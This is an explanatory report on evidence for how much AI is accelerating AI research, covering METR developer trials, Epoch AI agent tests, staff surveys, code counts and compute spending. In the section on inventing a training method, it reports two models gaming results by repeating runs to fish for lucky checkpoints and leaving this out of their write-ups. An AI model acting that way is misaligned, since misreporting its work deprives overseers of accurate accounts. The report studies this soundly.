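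In late 2025, Redwood Research worked out what would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, to come true by early 2027. It estimated that AI would have to be speeding up Anthropic's research engineers almost threefold by June 2026 and fivefold by September. It also said the forecast would clearly have failed if, by July 2027, AI obviously still couldn't do what Anthropic had described, including running AI research almost without human help. Outsiders might have to wait longer to find out if Anthropic kept its strongest models internal, but Redwood Research expected strong public evidence soon afterwards, from either a release or credible disclosures. Redwood Research constructed these milestones itself because Anthropic had published very few intermediate predictions. The 2026 milestones concern engineers' productivity,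 which outsiders can't learn from a benchmark.

The answer to the objection depends heavily on how long a company might keep an acceleration hidden. The figure of 0.2 assumes a one-in-eight chance that the company hides the change for the full eighteen months, and a one-in-ten chance that outsiders miss a change that has reached them. If the chance that the company hides it for that long is 60% instead, the probability of seeing nothing rises from 0.2 to 0.64. The ratio falls to about 1.4, and someone who began by giving an acceleration a 50% probability should lower it only to 42%. If the company were certain to hide the change, public scores would look the same whether or not progress had accelerated, so uneventful months would provide no evidence, however many passed.

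That last case could arise if a company never released its best research models and sold only weaker ones that improved at the old pace. People can also end up assuming it in an argument, if they suppose a longer delay each time the acceleration fails to appear by the predicted date. By the formula, a doubling in the pace of progress stays hidden only if the delay grows by one month for every two that pass. After a few years, the company would need to have models far better than anything it sells, and evidence from inside the company would then matter much more than another public score.

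Even strong evidence shows only how fast progress was in the past. With a fixed six-month release delay, outsiders at month 18 have seen only the models from the first 12 months. They may be able to tell whether the pace of progress doubled at month 0, but if it doubled at month 15, they would not see a model from the faster period until after month 21.

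## Experiments on developers and on AI agents doing research

The most direct way to find out whether AI saves time is to have people do some tasks with it and some without, and compare the times. Early experiments of this kind mostly found gains, but on artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. Studies of real work usually counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done.

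### Developers with and without AI

METR tried to avoid both problems in a randomized trial that ran from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real bugs and features to work on in large public software projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use it. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, longer code or more finely divided work could not count as a gain.

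The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which is a task speed-up of 0.84. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

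The developers could tell a long task from a short one, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. This is a reason for caution about any survey in which a company's staff estimate their own gains.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and they complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI.

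The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the data barely ruled out no effect. The AI tools tested are also long out of date. By late 2026, the trial was better evidence of how badly people can misjudge their own speed than of how AI affects it.

### Why a repeat of the trial gave unclear results

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to task speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include zero effect. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted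 to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

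This bias could be large. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a 2.8-fold speed-up. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will show no speed-up. But the 2.8 figure may overstate AI's value to her, because she might not have done the two long tasks without it.

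METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thought this probably discouraged more of the developers who disliked working without AI, which would again make the measured speed-up too small. The cut also makes the results harder to compare with those of the earlier trial, since the two groups of developers had different reasons to take part.

Other developers submitted tasks but did not finish them if the coin flip ruled out AI. One completed none of his. If people mainly abandoned the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is.

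Even the time people spent was hard to measure. A developer might set an agent to work, turn to an unrelated task, and come back when the agent had finished. Recording the whole interval would understate the speed-up, while recording only the minutes the developer gave the AI-assisted task their attention could overstate it by leaving out the time lost switching back and forth.

Some developers chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, which could also have inflated the apparent benefit. The time they saved may have been worth less than it seemed. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, for example by writing more or fewer tests, which could bias the comparison either way.

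METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The 2025 slowdown is no longer reliable evidence that AI companies gain little from AI, but the follow-up doesn't establish a large gain either.

### The same task for everyone

METR later tried a design in which participants could not choose their tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tuned a model, which means it gave an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in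 eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Nobody had to work without AI, so nobody had that reason to refuse. But the pilot measured only the gain from using a better model. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster than they would have been without AI, the total gain from Fable 5 was larger than 1.8.

The gain in researchers' total output could still be much smaller, because few researchers spend all their time making scripts run faster. If this work took up a quarter of a researcher's time and nothing else changed, a 1.8-fold speed-up would raise their total output by about 12%. The task also suits AI unusually well, because timing a script is enough to check whether it runs faster.

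### Agents on a problem with a clear score

Other tests measure what AI agents achieve alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. In July 2026, METR (2026) compared the cost of agents with that of human contestants. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had agents work on a version from March 2026 that trained the model in about 86 seconds.

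The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even in the best case, though, agents achieved more than people would have for the same money only on budgets up to about $3,000. People did better on larger budgets.

METR explained this with a model in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly and cheaply, then run out, so running the same agent twice does not double the gain. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost went on experiments rather than the AI itself, although METR thought a better set-up would waste less. It concluded that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on NanoGPT, but said people working with agents still might.

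Agents have done better on some other problems of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts, including one on training small language models. In all of them, a program could score each attempt, so an agent could go on trying changes and keep the ones that raised the score.

### Inventing a training method

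In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a new method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared agents with the inventors of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model receives only a score for each attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) designed SDPO to use richer feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, so that a model can teach itself from its mistakes.

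Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked them to invent a better one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, which is one AI chip running for about four months and costs thousands of dollars.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

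Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the ones that scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. A researcher who delegates a project like this has to check the results carefully, which uses up some of the time she saved.

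Before Epoch AI published the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had difficulty making the idea work as well as coming up with it.

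The test covers only one method, and Epoch AI chose one that had succeeded. It didn't give human researchers the same task and budget, and many of them might also have found nothing. The 15% therefore compares an agent's best effort with a successful human project rather than a typical one.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a broader task. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked it to write its own paper, which one or more of the original authors graded. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

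The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did the engineering themselves. Most of the study's co-authors had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

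The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents started with sensible ideas, similar to their own early ones. The agents then dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result.

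When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same way, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The sample is still only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team also disclosed that some members were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design. The team released reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation of the results.

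Newer tests suggest a similar divide. METR published its latest capability results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

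Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models still did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

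### Faster engineering without more discoveries

Together, these studies make it plausible that AI could greatly speed up a company's engineering without producing many more discoveries. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a year and ten lead to a useful discovery. AI lets it run 200, but the extra 100 are less promising and only two of them work, so doubling the number of experiments produces only 20% more discoveries.

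Finished engineering work is not always usable either. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

But agents that fail alone may still be valuable to a good researcher. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked the judgement to recognise a weak result and change direction, which an experienced person could supply in a short conversation. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Epoch AI tested agents working with such a person. METR's pilot did, but only on a task where progress was easy to measure.

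### From outside tests to an AI company

Outsiders may also not be testing what a company's staff use. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested that limited version, Fable 5's failure in that test could understate what Anthropic's researchers can do with the model. Outsiders' early access is also usually brief. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, it had ten business days to test the model and used five tasks.

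Companies can also spend far more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at public prices. Over six days, that comes to $42,000, or 14 times what Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent. A bigger budget might not have helped agents that left half of theirs unspent, but it would let a company make many separate attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of finding something useful, 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Researchers would then have to find any real success among dozens of attempts that the agents might all report as successful.

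Outside tests could also overstate how useful AI is to a company. METR notes that agents may do well on small or textbook problems and still add nothing to methods that experts have improved for years. Ideas are also quick to check in the NanoGPT contest, where a training run takes less than two minutes, whereas checking some changes to a company's largest models may take millions of dollars of computing.

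How much the agents' failures matter depends on what kind of work produces a company's progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that progress requires open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a known score. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in both studies, yet it helped train a smaller model at OpenAI, which the company said saved its researchers several weeks. AI could already be speeding up progress considerably if most of it comes from work like that, but if progress depends more on finding methods like SDPO, much of the extra engineering may lead only to more failed experiments.

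## What staff report and what code counts show

AI companies could run experiments on their own researchers, but they most often publish figures that are easier to collect. They ask staff how much more productive AI makes them, and they count the code that staff produce. Both figures have risen steeply, but neither is the same as researcher uplift.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. When METR asked how much faster they worked with AI, the median answer was 3 times. METR also asked three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves,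 working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

The answers differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she works 40 hours and AI doesn't speed up the other 36, the same work would have taken her 156 hours without AI, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But without AI she would not have built the website and would have spent those four hours on other work. If the website is worth twice as much as that other work, her week is worth 44 hours of her old work, a gain of 10%.

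Asking people how much faster AI makes them can also understate its value, because AI may let them do important work they couldn't do before. METR expects this to matter less than the opposite error, and thinks speed gains usually overstate value. It was surprised only that the gap between speed and value in its survey was not larger.

Estimates that don't rely on people's own impressions have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times for seven METR technical staff in January 2026, on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The author thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because the staff had chosen which tasks to give the agent and few would have done all of them by hand.

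Survey answers about value can also be wrong. Seven people in METR's survey claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about its 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

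METR used the same wording to ask people to estimate their gain for March 2025 and March 2026 and to forecast it for March 2027. The medians were 1.3, 2 and 2.5. The trend could be more reliable than any single figure, because someone who always overstates by the same factor would still get the growth right. But respondents gave all three answers in one sitting and estimated the March 2025 gain from memory.

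### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic reports staff estimates of productivity gains in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models and describe their abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it surveyed 16 technical staff, whose estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or twice the output, and the mean was 152%.

In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. This survey and the Opus 4.6 survey covered different people, so they don't show that the new model doubled everyone's gain. For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic deliberately included staff who were not heavy users, and it noted that earlier surveys of heavy users had produced higher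 figures.

The March question was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded cases like the academic's website. Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about such details. METR guessed that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on because of AI. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude.

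Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, complained that outsiders could not tell what "four times" meant. It could mean researcher uplift, or that AI is as useful as quadrupling the staff, which is worth much less. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, in which case the figure has the same flaw as the academic's 3.9. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess for researcher uplift was about 1.55. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

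Anthropic has evidence that first impressions of a new model tend to be too favorable. In the early weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that people had underrated.

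### METR's criticism of the February survey

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used the survey of 16 staff as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model, with three months of improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. After contacting the five who had not answered "unlikely", Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

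METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so people who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as people who thought it was zero. The survey also received only sixteen answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard. One of these five people never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

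METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research.

Most of these flaws would make a model look less capable than it is, but people who overrate their own speed make it look more useful than it is. The 16 staff answered both kinds of question in the same survey, so marking everything down by a fixed amount would not correct the results. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work.

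### Eight times as much code

Code counts don't depend on staff opinions. Anthropic counts the lines of code that staff merge into the company's shared codebase. The daily number per contributor hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

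Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. It is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so a minority of very prolific people could account for much of the rise.

OpenAI's public code shows a similar change on a smaller scale. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2% of their working days. A year later, they did so on 8%. Nobody could write that much by hand in a day, so AI must have contributed. But on three-quarters of working days in the later period, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth. The estimates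 are rough, because on a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

### From code to research output

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implied for researcher uplift at Anthropic. He used the Cobb-Douglas rule again, this time with code and all other research work as the two inputs:

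researcher uplift = (growth in code)^β

Here β is the share of research time spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and AI does nothing for the other work, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. One half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty about it. The uplift would be 2 if β were one third, and 4 if it were two-thirds.

The result depends much less on whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. Kwa recalculated it for different elasticities of substitution, assuming that researchers always divide their time in the most productive way:

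| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, more code is worth little unless the other work keeps up, so researchers cut their coding from half of their time to about a sixth. To produce eight times the code, they would need to write 23 times as much per hour. The extra code adds little by itself, but they have two-thirds more time for everything else. With an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding. They reach the same total by writing only 4.8 times as much per hour, but get less of the other work done. The total amount of code depends on both how fast people write it and how much time they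 choose to spend on it, and in this model the two effects nearly cancel.

The same reasoning rules out the extreme cases. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers could at most double their code, however fast the AI, because they would run out of time for the other work. Kwa also thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers code 23 times faster or spend less than 17% of their time coding, which would rule out elasticities below about 0.5. Anthropic could check this by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

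The rows agree closely partly by coincidence. To a first approximation, the elasticity makes no difference when code has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is near that. If code per contributor reached 20 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 with an elasticity of 2. Code counts could therefore become less informative about researcher uplift as they rise.

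Kwa's table also assumes that AI speeds up all code equally. AI probably helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences, such as code for a large experiment. When he assumed a much smaller speed-up for such code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Kwa then put 2.83 into Greenblatt's formula for labour and experiment compute and calculated that research and development is about 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of progress to better methods, so overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not doubled its rate of progress, even though Kwa's uplift is well above 2.

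### Objections to the estimate

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa looked at ten developers from METR's 2025 trial and found that their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in output per person is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for length, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that the effect is much larger, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and in his experience the newer models don't write much longer code than the ones they replaced. Longer code would therefore explain little of the rise from 2.5 to 8. He is less sure what happens when people become too busy to read and trim the code.

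Much of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built web pages for watching their agents work, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one check. His model already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before, but people may be writing more low-value code than the model predicts. Kwa also gives a lower limit on its value. If AI makes someone 25 times faster at such a task, they produce in one hour what would take 25 hours by hand. If they choose their tasks sensibly, the result must be worth at least an hour of their ordinary work, so each of those 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary one.

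The calculation treats the time people spend on code as evidence of what the code is worth. But people may code more because coding with an AI can be more fun than other work, which would weaken the whole calculation. Kwa replies that the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed partly because they had little experience with AI, which isn't true of Anthropic's staff. Still, he accepts that many people enjoy coding more than they used to, and he expects the distortion to grow as AI improves.

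The number of contributors might also have changed. If people who rarely write code stopped contributing, the average per contributor would rise without anyone producing more, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely. If sales staff had started writing small programs, they would have lowered the average, and the true rise among engineers would be more than eightfold.

Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He notes that he counted only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83 would become 3.22.

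Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. He takes the objections more seriously and notes that their effects multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic produces only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the uplift is about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about whom the figure covers. Anthropic counts everyone who contributes code, and at a company that sells software, many people write code unrelated to training models.

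Without better data, outsiders can't tell which of them is closer. Anthropic could narrow the gap by having a model strip unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing how much remains, or by publishing separate counts for research and product code.

### Why products may change so little

Some of the extra code improves products in ways that no benchmark measures. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service for software developers by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes would increase a count of merged code and an engineer's estimate of time saved, and would make the service more reliable for customers, but they would not make the model better at answering questions.

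Individual gains also don't add up to an equal gain for the company. An engineer who writes twice as much code can truthfully report that her output has doubled, even if her changes then wait for review. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Even when extra code helps to improve models, their progress speeds up much less than code output grows. Greenblatt's formula and two-thirds share put overall progress at about 1.4 times its usual speed with Kwa's central uplift of 2.5, and about 1.2 times with Rush's figures. A company whose models normally gain 10 points a year on a capabilities index could then report eight times as much code in a quarter, while its best internal model gained only half a point to one point more than usual in that quarter.

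## Where the extra effort goes: failed experiments, infrastructure and side work

Spending on computing also shows where research effort goes, and most of it never goes directly into a product. This was already true in 2024, before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development. Only about a tenth paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released or announced. The rest went to work such as experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

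### How Epoch AI arrived at a tenth

The total comes from press reports about documents OpenAI shared with investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The final runs cost about $480 million, which would be 12% of the total if the research cost were not spread ($4 billion) and 8% if it were spread over three years ($6 billion).

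One model, GPT-4.5, accounts for most of that $480 million. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of each range give a cost of about $390 million. The highest values give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the total.

For most other models, Epoch AI started from the number of operations in the run:

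cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation on chips that peak at about 10^15 operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

The $4.5 billion for everything else is what remains after subtracting the final runs. Nobody outside OpenAI has counted the experiments, so the estimate doesn't distinguish useful tests from wasted ones. The investor documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The estimate measures dollars rather than calculations, and chips running experiments tend to sit idle more often than those doing final runs. If final runs had 30% utilisation and other work 15%, final runs would account for a tenth of the spending but 18% of the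 calculations.

### Other companies and later years

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, to allow for the time between training and release.

| Company and spending period | Research computing | Share on final runs |
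|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed total leaves out hardware it owns. Denain and Wu had expected both companies to need fewer experiments than OpenAI, since they could copy what already worked elsewhere. Only MiniMax fits that expectation, but three companies are too few to show whether they were right.

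No comparable breakdown exists for a leading company since 2024, though some totals do. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. GPT-5, released that year, had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more computing to develop, including experiments. Anyone tracking only final training runs would have thought OpenAI was putting in less effort.

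Epoch AI put Anthropic's cost of training models at $4.1 billion in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put compute spending for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure.

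These totals allow a rough check on whether final runs are still a small share of spending. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. A run of that size would cost about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. Half of the $8.9 billion would pay for about 20 such runs, or about eight at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour. The check is rough because Anthropic uses a mixture of chips and its largest models may have needed more operations, but final runs are unlikely to have taken most of the money.

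Some of the remainder goes to work that isn't meant to raise capability scores. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, in one week, safety work used about 6% of research computing and AI-driven research used about 12%. Anthropic expects such figures to change if companies agree to slow down.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. This spending is an input to research, and some of it buys code of little value.

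Experiments and side work can keep a gain from AI out of products only if they take a growing share of researchers' time. If researchers become twice as productive and divide their time as before, twice as much work goes into products too, even if products get a small share of that time. To test whether the share has grown, outsiders would need breakdowns of the same company's work from before and after AI sped up its research, and they have at most the first.

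### More experiments, fewer successes per experiment

Extra experiments add few discoveries if the added ideas are less promising, but they can add many failures. For example, a team might test 100 ideas a year, of which 5 work, and then use AI to test 300 a year. If the 200 added ideas were as good as the original 100, the team would get 15 successes. If only 1 in 100 of the added ideas works, it gets 7 successes, and its failures rise from 95 to 293.

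If the company ran three times as many tests with the same amount of computing, each test would get a third as much. Tadepalli argued that this gives the company a reason to expand its research computing.

Running more experiments can make commercial sense even when most of the extra ones fail. Suppose each test costs $50,000, and 1 in 20 of the original tests succeeded but only 1 in 100 of the extra ones does. Each success then costs $5 million instead of $1 million. An idea that cuts 2% from the cost of a $400 million training run saves $8 million, so the extra tests are still worth running. The company could have good reason to triple its research budget while its models improved only slightly faster.

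Researchers may take a while to notice that the extra ideas yield few real improvements, because bad ideas sometimes pass tests. Suppose a small test passes 90% of good ideas and, by chance, 5% of bad ones. If five of 100 ideas are good, about nine pass, and half of those are real improvements. If the team tries 300 ideas and seven are good, about 21 pass, but only six are real improvements. The team then has more than twice as many promising results and needs larger tests to find out which to trust. Staff surveyed before those tests could honestly report a very productive year.

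Counting successes can also make the extra work look less valuable than it is, since some ideas matter far more than others. Five improvements of 2% each make training about 10% more efficient, and seven make it about 15% more efficient. If one of the two extra improvements is 30% instead of 2%, the total gain is about 46%. A company might therefore accept hundreds of failures for a small chance of a large discovery, and see little return for years.

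### What a failure is worth

A failed experiment can save money later by ruling something out. Suppose a company has ten designs for a new model, exactly one of which works, and has no way to guess which. Trying them at full scale in random order would take 5.5 attempts on average. If small tests correctly rule out five of the designs first, the average drops to 3. At $400 million an attempt, those failed tests save an average of $1 billion. The working model would arrive sooner, but it wouldn't score any higher.

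A team learns much from failed experiments only when there are few alternatives and the tests are reliable. If it rules out one idea in a thousand, it learns almost nothing about the rest. A method can also fail a small test even though it would have worked on a larger model, and AI agents have abandoned sensible research ideas after weak tests. A wrong result like this is worse than no result if nobody tries the idea again because of it.

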